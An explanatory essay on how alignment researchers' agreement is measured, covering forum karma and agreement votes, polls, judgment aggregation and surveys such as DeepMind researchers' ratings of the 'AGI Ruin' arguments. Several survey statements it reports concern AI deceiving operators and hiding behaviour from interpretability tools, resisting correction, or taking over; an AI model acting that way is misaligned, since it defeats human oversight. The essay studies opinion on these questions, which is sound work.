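# Voting on single claims as a way to measure agreement among AI alignment researchers

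## Alignment forums, claims and the meaning of agreement

AI alignment researchers try to build AI systems whose goals and behaviour match what people want, including systems that may become far more capable than their supervisors. Some of this work is engineering, such as training systems with human feedback and testing whether a trained system is safe, both of which the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) covers at length. Some is closer to mathematics or philosophy, such as theories of how a rational agent should make decisions. Researchers disagree about how hard the problem is and which of this work will help.

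Claim-level voting, in which each person judges each claim in an argument separately, is one way to find out where alignment researchers agree. The field's discussion sites usually use whole-post voting, in which a reader gives one up or down vote to an entire post, however many claims it makes. A reader who accepts nine of a post's ten claims and a reader who thinks the post is wrong but well written may both vote it up, and their votes look the same in the score.

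### Why the argument happens on forums

Much of the field's debate takes place on three websites as well as in papers. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning where AI has become a main subject. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and is meant for researchers. The LessWrong team runs it on the same code and database as LessWrong, and only members can post there without review. By 2021, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments for it, according to the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*

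The AI Alignment Forum's founders wrote, in a passage on the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that the internet allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They listed "distributed rating of quality" among a forum's advantages and explained the phrase as peer review, so they expected readers' ratings to do some of a referee's work.

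Academic publishing has not filled the gap. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), founders of the new Alignment Journal, wrote that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, while machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability. Forums publish work immediately, they wrote, but feedback is "extremely uneven" and often only the most popular work gets deep expert review. They gave priority to papers that need a stricter assessment than a blog post gets but do not suit a machine-learning conference.

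By early September 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting its first papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It rejects position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now it is unlikely to review work on AI governance. So arguments about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it will probably stay on the forums. There, votes on a post or comment add up to its karma, a weighted sum that affects how visible it is. Readers can often cast a separate agreement vote on whether a comment is right.

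### What a map of agreement would be for

Alignment researchers disagree about where their own field stands. Partly for this reason, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems, polled forum readers on contested claims in the summer of 2026. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, reported that the people they talked to had "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". On LessWrong, CaML wrote more strongly of "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions". These are impressions from conversations, and nobody had measured the spread. But if the organisers are right, people in the field misjudge each other's views as well as disagreeing about AI, and a decent count could correct those misjudgments even if it didn't resolve the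 disagreements.

The count would help a group choose its next project. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, the report on the second round of polls, argues that a group can better direct its research if it knows where the field is uncertain. The report also mentions making convincing arguments to outside stakeholders. A policymaker might want a way to tell whether a researcher who gives advice speaks for most of the field or for a handful of people. The count would also show researchers which debates are worth having. At present, two researchers may argue for an hour before finding out that neither considers the point important.

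None of this would show who is right. In CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the organisers told voters that they hoped to map "core areas of (dis)agreement" and were not looking for the right answers.

### Claims, cruxes and maps

A claim is a single statement that a person can accept or reject without accepting or rejecting the rest of the argument. One example from the June polls is "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining" (pretraining is the first long phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text). The Alignment Journal asks that a conceptual argument be "precise enough to be wrong". This is a fair standard for claims too, but it is hard to meet. CaML had to add footnotes to the second round of polls. One statement was that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, will become useless. CaML explained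 in a footnote that "useless" meant that nobody should any longer treat the results as evidence about how models behave outside the test.

A crux is a claim or future event that would change a person's conclusion if it were settled. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, gives the example of someone who thinks pupils should wear uniforms because they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If learning that uniforms have no such effect would change that person's mind, the effect is a crux. If the other side's view depends on the same point, the two have a "double crux" and can look for evidence about it. CFAR advises people to define their terms first and to look for their own cruxes before they hear the other person's. It also allows for cases in which someone has, say, eight supporting beliefs and any five would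 suffice, so settling one claim would not change that person's mind.

An argument map is a diagram that links each claim to the claims that support or oppose it. A small one could start from the pretraining claim. Paolo Bova, a commenter on the June polls, leaned towards accepting it, saying there is good evidence that values in the training data matter a lot for current systems. That reason would go in a box below the claim, with an arrow showing support. Bova also thought it plausible that later training could be enough after a fairly neutral pretraining phase, which would go in another box as an objection. Readers could then vote on each box.

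Once researchers have voted on claims, their votes have to be combined. Judgment aggregation is the study of rules for combining individuals' judgments on linked claims into a group judgment, and List (2008), in *Judgment aggregation*, asks how a group can keep its collective judgments consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates the difficulty with a court case in which a defendant is liable if, and only if, the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both premises and finds the defendant liable. The second accepts only that the contract forbade the action, and the third accepts only that the defendant did it, so both find no liability. Two of the three judges therefore accept each premise, but two reject the conclusion, so the majority positions contradict one another even though each judge's reasoning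 is valid.

Two more terms describe ways a vote can go wrong. Herding is voting based on the votes already visible instead of one's own judgment. For example, a reader sees a comment with forty points, assumes that others have checked it, and adds a vote. Manipulation is casting votes, recruiting voters or choosing claims to change the result rather than to report a belief. An author who asks six colleagues to vote for a post they have not read is manipulating its score.

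### Three things people mean by agreement

"Most researchers agree with this claim" can mean that they accept the statement itself, that they accept what it implies for risk or for research, or that they accept the overall conclusion it is supposed to support. A researcher can easily accept one of these and not another, and the comments under the June polls include examples of each kind of mismatch.

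The researcher Michael Dickens called the pretraining claim the wrong question. He did not expect any current approach to work, and thought that whatever does work will look like neither pretraining nor post-training (the later phases, which shape how a model behaves). Brazilek replied that the organisers had worded the claim so that people with this view would vote "disagree". People who think post-training is sufficient would also vote "disagree". Two people with nearly opposite views of the danger can therefore cast the same vote, one because they think today's methods are good enough and the other because they think all of them will fail.

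People who agree on a claim can also disagree about what it means for research. Commenting on whether research into the suffering of digital minds is tractable enough to work on, Tristan Katz thought it important that some people do this research, but said that some already do and that extra labour would probably bring little benefit. In a vote on whether the topic matters, Katz would be on the same side as someone who wants to double the number of people working on it.

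Agreement on a conclusion can hide even more. In social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, a unanimous preference that depends on mutually inconsistent reasons is called "spurious unanimity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of two men who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, one alignment researcher might support a pause in AI development because they think current safety methods are nearly ready and need a few more years, while another supports it because they think current methods will never work. A poll would record both as in favour of the pause, though their agreement might end within its first year.

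Opinions about the conclusion can also affect votes on the claims. One June statement was that partially aligned transformative AIs are likely to be stable under reflection. The organisers meant that an AI sharing most but not all human values would keep the values it had. Nick Laing wrote that the world was more likely to survive the arrival of such AI than to end, and so "I feel like I have to vote agree here". Tidmarsh pointed out that the statement was only about whether the AIs would later change their own values, and that such a change could turn out well or badly for people. This is one comment, and Laing was openly unsure. But if many voters reason this way, the totals on separate claims will partly reflect voters' general optimism, and will look more consistent than their thinking about the claims is.

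### Four tests for a vote total

How well a vote total measures agreement depends on whether the votes are independent, whether they reflect informed belief, whether the count includes the right people, and whether the result is hard to manipulate.

Independence matters because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each of $n$ voters judges a factual question correctly with the same probability $p > 1/2$, and the votes are independent given the true answer. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. If the 101 voters instead copy three opinion leaders, with about a third following each, there are still 101 votes,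 but the majority is right only about 65% of the time, the same as with three voters.

Herding is the obvious threat here, but votes would not be fully independent even if the scores were hidden. Voters who share evidence can all be wrong when that evidence is misleading. According to the same encyclopedia entry, on realistic assumptions the majority's chance of being right levels off below certainty, however many people vote. Alignment researchers read many of the same posts, so this limit applies even if they never look at a score.

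Condorcet's other assumption, that voters do better than chance, matters just as much. If $p$ is 0.4, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. For most alignment claims, $p$ can't be worked out because nobody knows the answers. A more modest standard is signal quality, meaning how well a vote total reflects what informed people believe about the claim. It falls when voters misread the claim or vote on something else, such as how much they like the author.

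The field has no agreed list of who counts as informed. In 2021 the AI Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 full members, and its team warned that people who work on alignment professionally might not qualify, even if they were doing really great work. Counting only members' votes would therefore leave out many competent people. LessWrong and the EA Forum admit a much wider public, so their totals would include many people who have read little on the question. The right group of voters probably also changes from claim to claim. MacKinlay and Riedel trace some of the gaps in peer review to a lack of suitable reviewers for certain kinds of work, and claims from such work would have few suitable voters for the same reason.

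Manipulation can be well-meant. A reader who mildly agrees with a claim but thinks its score is too high may vote it down to correct the score, and that vote misreports the reader's belief. Recruiting friends to vote is cruder and perhaps easier to spot. Manipulation through the choice of claims is the hardest to police, because whoever writes the list decides what people can agree about. CaML was open about picking questions that mattered to its own work, and it invited readers to point out false assumptions in them. Wording alone can also change how much agreement a claim gets. One June statement was that multipolar worlds, in which many powers compete and none dominates, "will" compete away more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. A commenter, PipFoweraker, objected that "will" is not "could". With "could", the statement would presumably have drawn more agreement without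 anyone changing their mind.

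## What votes on whole posts and comments record

LessWrong and the EA Forum have years of votes, many of them on posts about AI risk. Karma, the main score on both sites, is a poor guide to which claims readers accept, partly because nobody designed it for that. The sites have since added agreement votes, reactions to highlighted text and polls, which are better guides.

### How karma works

A LessWrong reader can vote a post or comment up or down at two strengths. One click casts a normal vote, and clicking and holding casts a strong vote. The number of points depends on the voter's own karma, which grows as other people upvote that person's posts and comments. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last edited in April 2024, gives the scale, and these are some of its steps:

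| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

From 100 karma up, each tenfold increase in karma adds three or four points to a user's strong vote. A user with 10,000 karma can cancel the votes of nine newcomers with one strong vote. The EA Forum took its voting system from LessWrong.

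The EA Forum asks people not to use karma to show agreement. Its guidelines recommend a strong upvote when a reader has learned something important or thinks many more people would benefit from the post, and they advise against one that means "I agree and want others to see this opinion first". A strong downvote is for spam, manipulation or serious errors of fact and reasoning. Some voters follow this advice and others vote for whatever they agree with, so the karma total mixes judgments of quality with agreement in unknown proportions.

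Posts with more karma also stay on the front page longer, so more people read and vote on them. Since most votes are upvotes, the extra votes usually raise the score further. If 80% of voters upvote a post and 20% downvote it, with every vote worth one point, the post scores +30 with 50 voters and +300 with 500, although the larger group liked it no better. A post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes also gets the same score, +20, as one with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes, even though the second post divided its readers.

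A post's score depends partly on how many people vote, which most helps posts on subjects everyone has an opinion about. Staff of the EA Forum pointed out that all ten of the highest-karma posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although such posts received less than a third of the year's karma. They worried that the list of top posts would give newcomers a skewed idea of what the forum's users care about. Many readers don't feel able to judge a technical alignment post and so don't vote on it, which means that a low score may only reflect a small number of voters.

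### The same score from opposite opinions

Even if every reader saw a post and voted only on whether they agreed with it, the score might still not show which claims they believed. Suppose a post makes three claims, A, B and C, and each of 100 readers casts a one-point vote, up if they accept at least two of the claims and down otherwise. In the first case, 60 readers accept only A and B, and 40 accept only C. In the second, 20 accept only A and B, 20 only B and C, 20 only A and C, and 40 accept none. The post scores 20 in both cases, but a majority accepts A and B in the first, while no claim has majority support in the second.

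| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score | Accept A | Accept B | Accept C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 60 | 40 | +20 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Case 2 | 60 | 40 | +20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The post scores +20 in both cases. In case 1 a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B. In case 2 readers reject every claim by 60 to 40. Case 2 is an example of Ostrogorski's paradox, in which a party can win an election while most voters oppose its position on every issue. The paradox is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, a political scientist who objected that parties force voters to accept or reject a whole programme.

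Under the voting rule in the example, as many as 73 of the 100 readers could vote up, for a score of +46 instead of +20, while a majority rejects each claim. Even at +20, any number of readers could accept a given claim. If the 60 upvoters all accept B and C, for instance, it's possible that nobody accepts A.

Readers of a long post probably forgive a few points they think are wrong, and many upvote posts they think are mistaken but useful. A majority of upvotes therefore doesn't guarantee a majority for each of the three claims, as it would if readers upvoted only when they accepted all three. Since the site records only the vote, nobody can work out from the total how many readers accept each claim.

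In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that month with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", in which he accepts some of the list and rejects much of it. Both posts are among the highest-scoring in LessWrong's history, but the scores don't show why readers upvoted them. The same readers may have upvoted both because they found both worth reading, or each post may have had its own supporters. Some readers may also have agreed with both posts where they overlap. The scores also contain no information about any single item on Yudkowsky's list, so a later survey of DeepMind researchers had to cover the items one at a time.

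### Karma and later judgment

Karma might still pick out the posts that readers value years later, and LessWrong and the EA Forum have each held votes that allow a rough check. In LessWrong's annual Review, users vote on older posts to select those that have held up best. After the Review of posts from 2018, a user compared the Review votes with karma and found a correlation of 0.355, which means that differences in karma account for about 13% of the variation in Review votes. Voters had heavily marked down one post because of who wrote it, and without that post the correlation was 0.425 and the share about 18%.

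The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and then became hard to see. One commenter took this as weak evidence of a cascade, in which posts attract upvotes because they are already highly rated. Another suspected that the old voting system had inflated the scores of very popular posts. Everyone voted at full strength until June 2018, when LessWrong introduced the choice between normal and strong votes.

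Nathan Young compared karma on the EA Forum with the Decade Review, in which any user could give older posts between −9 and +9 points. *Karma Police* reports a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings, after adjusting for the smaller number of voters in the forum's early years. Young looked for the top 150 posts in the Decade Review among the top 371 posts by karma. More than half were missing from the karma list, and Young gave each of these a rank of 1,000.

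That makes the 0.47 hard to interpret, since it would change if the missing posts had their real ranks. The method also misses posts with very high karma that did badly in the Decade Review, because they would not be among the 150 and so could not lower the correlation. Young called the analysis mediocre and possibly mistaken, and gave karma a passing grade. A smaller comparison of the karma of eight prize-winning EA Forum posts with one researcher's estimates of their value gave a correlation of about 0.4, but with only eight posts this could easily be chance.

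Exposure probably explains part of each of these correlations. People mostly vote in a review for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts that karma kept on the front page. Even if readers chose at random which of the posts they had read to support, widely read posts would collect more votes in both rounds. Shared taste would have a similar effect, because many review voters also voted on the posts when they first came out. However, weak posts rarely reach a review, and leaving them out tends to lower a correlation. Nobody has measured how far these effects cancel out. Reviewers, like the original voters, judge whole posts, so even a perfect correlation would not show which claims they accepted.

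### The dispute over weighted votes

The LessWrong team defends weighted votes as a way to limit the influence of passing visitors. A team member argued that on most of the internet, newcomers dominate the voting whenever a thread becomes popular. The top posts in a specialist section of Reddit, a much larger discussion site, are often the ones that happened to reach its front page, and may have little to do with the section's subject. Weighting makes scores more stable and easier to interpret. The team member concluded that weighting had helped on average.

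Weighting also has a statistical justification. When independent voters differ in how often they are right about a yes-or-no question, the most accurate rule gives a voter who is right with probability $p$ a weight proportional to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A strong vote at 10,000 karma has nine times the weight of a newcomer's vote. If the newcomer is right 60% of the time, that weight would suit someone who is right about 97% of the time. It's hard to believe anyone is that reliable on contested alignment questions. Karma also measures how much a forum's readers have liked a person's writing, which may be only weakly related to how often that person is right.

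Critics of weighted voting mostly object to who ends up with the voting power. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* argues that weighting teaches readers that the big names are always right, and that this is harmful even if they nearly always are. Its mildest proposal is to keep displaying weighted scores but sort posts by unweighted ones. According to *Revisiting the karma system*, someone with fewer than a dozen posts on the EA Forum already had a strong vote worth five points. Strong votes have the greatest effect on comments, where so few people vote that one or two strong votes noticeably change the score.

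The argument came up again in April 2025, when Howard (2025), in *Poll*, asked EA Forum users whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. Howard feared groupthink, because people with popular views gain karma, which gives them more power to reward the same views. Toby Tremlett, who helps run the forum, replied that weighted votes keep moderation manageable and that most posts voted below zero deserve it. Another user, titotal, answered that the people with the most karma comment a lot in the forum's usual tone, so weighting protects existing habits, good or bad.

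A commenter called Jason gave an example in which three people cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people cast normal upvotes worth 2 points each. The comment scores $18 - 24 = -6$, even though three-quarters of its voters upvoted it. The nine could have used strong votes too, but they had no way of knowing that they were the majority. Jason suggested counting at most a third of the votes on either side as strong. The downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment would score +5.

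Jason worried less about the scale than about voters' freedom to choose when to cast strong votes. A user with 100 karma who casts them constantly can have more influence than one with a nine-point vote who rarely uses it. Some LessWrong users with powerful votes have said they hold back because a ten-point vote on a comment feels excessive. This gives people who don't hold back more influence over the result, and anyone who suspects that others use strong votes freely has a reason to do the same. For measuring agreement, this freedom matters more than the size of the weights, because it makes the total partly reflect voters' temperament.

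Howard's worry about groupthink depends on how much extra voting power karma brings. Knight Lee, another commenter, imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. With equal votes, a comment from the larger faction gets about twice as much karma. If voting power grew in proportion to karma, that advantage would rise to four times, then eight, then sixteen. Lee noted that voting power actually grows much more slowly. On LessWrong, doubling one's karma from 5,000 to 10,000 raises a strong vote only from 8 points to 9, so the larger faction's advantage would level off at around 2.3 times. Runaway growth therefore looks unlikely, though the smaller faction still starts at a disadvantage and ends up slightly worse off.

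Some defenders of the karma system pointed to its results. Abraham Rowe said that it had been running long enough for any entrenchment to show, and that controversial posts still regularly changed people's minds. Neel Nanda, who does interpretability research, thought the system selected for quality better than a more equal one would, and guessed that any penalty for dissent was minor in practice. Bob Jacobs objected that people put off by the karma system would have left or stopped taking part, so a debate on the forum would under-represent them. Nobody on either side produced voting data, but one commenter proposed testing whether the most upvoted posts match the views of the users with the most karma.

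In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, from August 2025, LessWrong's head administrator, Oliver Habryka, says that fewer people vote with each reply in certain long and heated threads. By about the third level of replies, moderators and a very small group of highly active users cast nearly all the votes. If the moderators don't vote, one side's replies reliably rise and the other side's fall. If they do, scores swing widely, because everyone still voting has a heavily weighted vote. The author of a post sees only the totals and may mistake the opinion of a handful of people for that of the site. Habryka had not looked at the vote records, which the team opens only to investigate abuse, and was not confident that this was the right explanation.

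If the pattern is real and extends to other threads, it makes comment scores less useful for measuring agreement. People in a dispute often find the exact point they disagree on only after several replies, and by then most readers have left.

### Agreement votes on comments

Before 2022, LessWrong readers who thought a comment was valuable but wrong had to choose which opinion to express with their vote. One member of the LessWrong team often felt this conflict and thought it gave arguments for popular conclusions an unfair advantage. After a trial in *Open Thread—Jan 2022*, LessWrong added a separate agreement vote to all new comment threads on 24 June 2022. The EA Forum followed about two months later. Agreement votes do not change the author's karma or the order of comments.

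The new vote lets readers upvote a comment and also record that they disagree with it, which karma alone can't show. Soon after the EA Forum introduced it, a user complained of being unable to imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Other users upvoted the complaint as a fair contribution and voted to disagree with it.

Such splits seem to be exceptions. When a user plotted the EA Forum's comments from 2022, those with more karma generally had higher agreement totals too. Readers offered three explanations. People may give too much karma to comments they agree with. Voters may also recognise true statements to some extent, and since true statements tend to be more useful, the two totals should rise together even if everyone votes carefully. Finally, both totals may depend on how many people read the comment.

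Karma and agreement can rise together just because some comments get more voters. Suppose that on every comment 70% of voters upvote and 60% agree, the rest vote the opposite way, and nobody lets one vote influence the other. With one-point votes, a comment with ten voters gets +4 karma and +2 agreement, while a comment with 200 voters gets +80 and +40. Across many such comments, karma and agreement would be almost perfectly correlated, for reasons unrelated to bias or truth. Comparing percentages instead of totals would remove this effect. Separating bias from truth is harder, since it requires comments whose accuracy someone can check independently, such as forecasts that later came true or failed.

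Agreement votes are weighted in the same way. A total of +9 may come from nine newcomers or from one veteran's strong vote, so it doesn't show how many people agree. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, instead displays the number of people on each side. In one example, it showed ten people agreeing and one disagreeing, where LessWrong's weighted total was 19. A headcount is much closer to what a study of agreement needs.

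Many comments make several claims, and an agreement vote on such a comment has the same defect as a vote on a post. A user pointed this out when LessWrong introduced agreement voting. Another user tried to work around the problem by writing an ordinary comment and posting claims from it as separate replies, so that readers could vote on each one. This method allows voting on single claims with existing tools and takes only a few minutes, but it relies on authors to split up their own arguments, and few have any reason to do so.

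Some EA Forum users have asked for agreement votes on posts. In *Feedback requested EA Forum reactions*, one of them argued that many posts consist of a few arguments and a conclusion, so disagreeing with the conclusion amounts to disagreeing with the post. Readers with mixed views could choose not to vote. The total would be cleaner, but it would leave out people who accept some of the arguments and reject others. Their votes would be the most useful for locating a disagreement, and without them opinion would look more divided than it is.

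### Reactions to highlighted text

LessWrong also lets readers attach a labelled icon, called a reaction, to a comment or a highlighted passage. Unlike votes, reactions show who left them. The labels in *LessWrong Reacts* include agreement, disagreement, "Strong Argument" and "Weak Argument". Two others let a reader mark a passage as a crux or not a crux, which no other voting tool on these forums records. Many readers might reject a claim that none of them thinks is important, and these two reactions could show that.

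In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito praised reactions as a way for many people to comment on "claims, and subclaims" without writing full replies. The same post announced the removal of eleven reactions that people had rarely used or had used badly. One let readers say they would bet that a statement was false, but it almost never led to a bet, and people used it to disagree more emphatically.

Reactions are a weak measure of opinion. *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts* describes the launch of reactions on posts, when readers could add a +1 to someone else's reaction to a passage but not a −1. Ten people might therefore endorse a "disagree" reaction while fifty silently reject it. Most passages get no reactions, and silence could mean that readers agree, don't care, or never got that far. The first person to react also chooses where the highlighted claim begins and ends. Reactions are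 better for finding disputed sentences, which someone could then put to a vote.

### Polls

LessWrong users have voted on single claims in a comment thread. *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* invited them to post one position per comment and to vote on everyone else's. They were to use karma to show interest in the topic and agreement votes to show whether they agreed with the position. Many of the positions were about alignment. One was that researchers worried about extinction should more often work at large AI companies. Another was that a university-style approach would improve agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason.

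Recording interest separately from agreement was a good idea, since a claim that divides people matters more if they also want to discuss it. One participant liked the thread but suggested collecting all the positions before voting starts, because early ones get more readers, and hiding the totals until a person has voted. The participant had tried hard not to be influenced by the counts and names but found it difficult. Experiments on visible votes suggest that this is a common problem.

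The EA Forum has a tool built for polling readers on single statements, which Tremlett (2025) describes in *Using the EA Forum's Poll Feature*. An author puts a statement in a post above a line with a label at each end. Readers place themselves along the line, and the site then invites them to explain their vote in a comment. An author can include as many polls as they like. The announcement of *DIY Debate Week*, an April 2025 event that introduced polls inside posts, suggested making an argument and adding a separate poll for each of its propositions.

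Votes were anonymous in the first version, which was built for a forum-wide event. The team later made them public because it expected people to take a public vote more seriously and to be curious about how others they recognised had voted. In the comments on *DIY Debate Week*, the team said that this had broadly worked. However, a researcher may not want to vote publicly against an employer's position or a funder's priorities, so the missing votes on such questions would probably lean one way.

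CaML's second round in 2026 shows how much more a poll can record than karma does. CaML collected 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or about 96 per statement, on a scale from −5 to +5. It published each statement's average and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Among those who voted on the statement, 84% agreed that AI systems that try to deceive their operators will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. On whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, voters split into two opposing camps, which a karma score would not have shown, and the standard deviation was 3.1 points, the highest in the forum poll.

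CaML also put 14 of the statements to a private panel of 14 researchers, who were much less sure about deceptive AIs, with an average of +0.4. The difference might reflect expertise, but the panel was small and unusual. A commenter, Howie Lempel, estimated that about five of its members worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, a far larger share than in alignment as a whole. The forum voters were also self-selected, and although CaML advertised the poll elsewhere, people could vote only on the EA Forum.

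Wording caused more trouble than sampling. One statement was that if animals still exist after artificial general intelligence arrives, animal suffering "will not persist". Some voters took this to mean that no animal would ever suffer again and rejected it as impossible. CaML had meant an overwhelming reduction, as one might call hunger in France solved. A commenter named Vasco said his answers to many statements could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on the definitions. He recommended defining each claim as strictly as a forecasting site would, though he accepted that fewer people would then take part.

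The scale can mean different things to different voters. CaML could not tell whether a vote in the middle came from someone who found the evidence balanced or someone who had no idea. In a separate EA Forum poll, *Bioweapons are an existential risk*, the midpoint had no agreed value. One voter took it to mean a risk of about 1 in 30, while another seemed to treat it as 1 in a million or even zero. Two people who both put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could therefore have voted on opposite sides of the midpoint.

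## Surveys that asked alignment researchers about single claims

Several surveys have asked people who work on alignment about individual claims and recorded each person's answer. These answers are more direct evidence of agreement than a forum score. But most of the surveys are small, and some of what their organisers learned is about how to word a claim rather than what researchers believe.

### Eight DeepMind researchers on "AGI Ruin"

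In 2022, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed the 43 arguments in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" to find which ones worried them most. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists eight members' ratings of each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", with "unclear" in the middle. Many of them added comments, and they spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind.

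The team listed nine arguments with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided it most, while the other 14 fell in between. The eight members largely agreed that AI will not stop at human ability and that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals could easily take over. They also largely agreed that training a system on a simple objective does not make the system pursue that objective internally. Most of the team accepted that corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, conflicts with reasoning that judges actions purely by their consequences.

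One of the four rejected arguments was that someone must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The team thought that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but disliked picturing this as a single dramatic act by a few people. It also doubted that a world needs the kind of plan Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind.

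Many of the arguments that divided the team were about what people could still do. Two of these were that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI and that weak, narrow AI systems won't be enough to end the danger. The team also split over whether any plan that humans can check would be powerful enough to save the world.

The team drew seven questions, which it called cruxes, from the disputed arguments. They include how powerful a system has to be to save the world, whether AI capabilities will rise smoothly, and whether AI will become useful for alignment research before it becomes capable of advanced deception. The last two are good candidates for cruxes because events could settle them. But the team does not report asking each member which answers would change their mind, so a question may have organised the group's discussion without being a crux for any member.

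The published tables sort the responses in each row from "agree" to "disagree". This keeps the respondents anonymous, but if three people reject one argument and three reject another, a reader can't tell whether they are the same three. If they are, the team may contain two camps rather than eight people with assorted doubts.

Eight is also a small number, although near-unanimity among eight people carries some information. If they were random draws from a field in which 70% accepted a claim, all eight would accept it only about 6% of the time. But these eight were colleagues who had discussed the arguments together, so their ratings are much weaker evidence about the field than eight independent ratings would be.

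### Accepting a statement but not its implication

The DeepMind team found a flaw in its method that matters for any vote on claims. People often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the danger. Many of these answers were recorded as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for the statement and for its implications for risk.

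On eight of the 43 arguments, someone answered "mostly agree" but commented that the argument was misleading or misleadingly true. One of these arguments was that catching a medium-strength AI planning to kill us would not tell us how to build a stronger AI that isn't planning to. All four people who commented on it mostly agreed, but one added that conclusive evidence of such a plan would dramatically change the conversation about AI risk, and another hoped that good oversight would prevent anyone from building the medium-strength AI.

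A single rating can also make opposite views look the same. Suppose Ana is sure that a statement is true but thinks it hardly affects the risk, while Ben doubts the statement but thinks it would be disastrous if true. Both might answer "unclear". If they rated truth and risk separately, Ana would rate the statement high on truth and low on risk, and Ben would do the reverse.

Some respondents attached conditions to their answers. One agreed that narrow AI is insufficient, "assuming #4", the argument that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI. Another accepted a later argument only if narrow AI is insufficient. A plain vote doesn't record these conditions. A researcher who changed their mind about cooperation might also have to change several other answers.

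*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* shows the same split four years later, grading the list again in light of newer AI systems. Its writer, who is not an alignment researcher, still agreed with most of the post but came away with a "distinctly negative" impression of Yudkowsky's case. The writer objected that many of the statements are hard to fault on their own, while the case relies mostly on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful". Counting only the statements the writer agreed with would have put them among Yudkowsky's supporters.

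A lot can also depend on how a claim is summarized. In the regrading, the writer judged the claim that the world can't just decide not to build AGI to be probably wrong. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky makes a narrower point in the rest of that paragraph, that restraint by powerful actors only delays the problem unless progress in hardware and software stops everywhere. In the DeepMind survey, some respondents rated the original arguments and others rated summaries of one or two sentences. The summary of this argument was just that the world can't decide not to build AGI. The argument was among those that divided the team, and some of that division may have come from people rating different claims.

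Another of the 43 arguments is that whatever makes an AI good at the problems we want it to solve will readily make it good at problems we don't want it to solve. It was one of the DeepMind team's nine points of strong agreement. The 2026 regrading marks it as wrong in the way that matters, because AI companies now spend heavily on training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky never denied that an AI can be good at one narrow task. On this reading, the argument is that an AI capable enough to do something like alignment research would also be good at things nobody wants. The two had to argue about what the claim was before they got to a factual disagreement, about how far training in one skill spreads to others.

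The person who ran the DeepMind survey later wrote, without having repeated it, that the overall pattern probably still held for the team or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement. The organiser had become more optimistic about global cooperation, and thought that current language models were surprisingly little inclined to pursue consequences, given how capable they were. A few people had asked for the survey template, but the organiser knew of no other group that had used it, and still wanted someone to run a version with two separate ratings.

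Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, gave a similar kind of answer in December 2025. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that none is strong enough to make it the default expectation. This is one person's view and can't replace a repeat of the survey, but someone who holds it could agree with many of the 43 statements and still reject the title.

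### What a panel of fourteen can show

In its second round of polls, CaML asked both EA Forum users and its private panel of 14 researchers to rate the same 14 statements from −5 to +5, so the two groups' answers can be compared.

Two of the results look like disagreements between experts and the wider community. One is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The other is about s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) and x-risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

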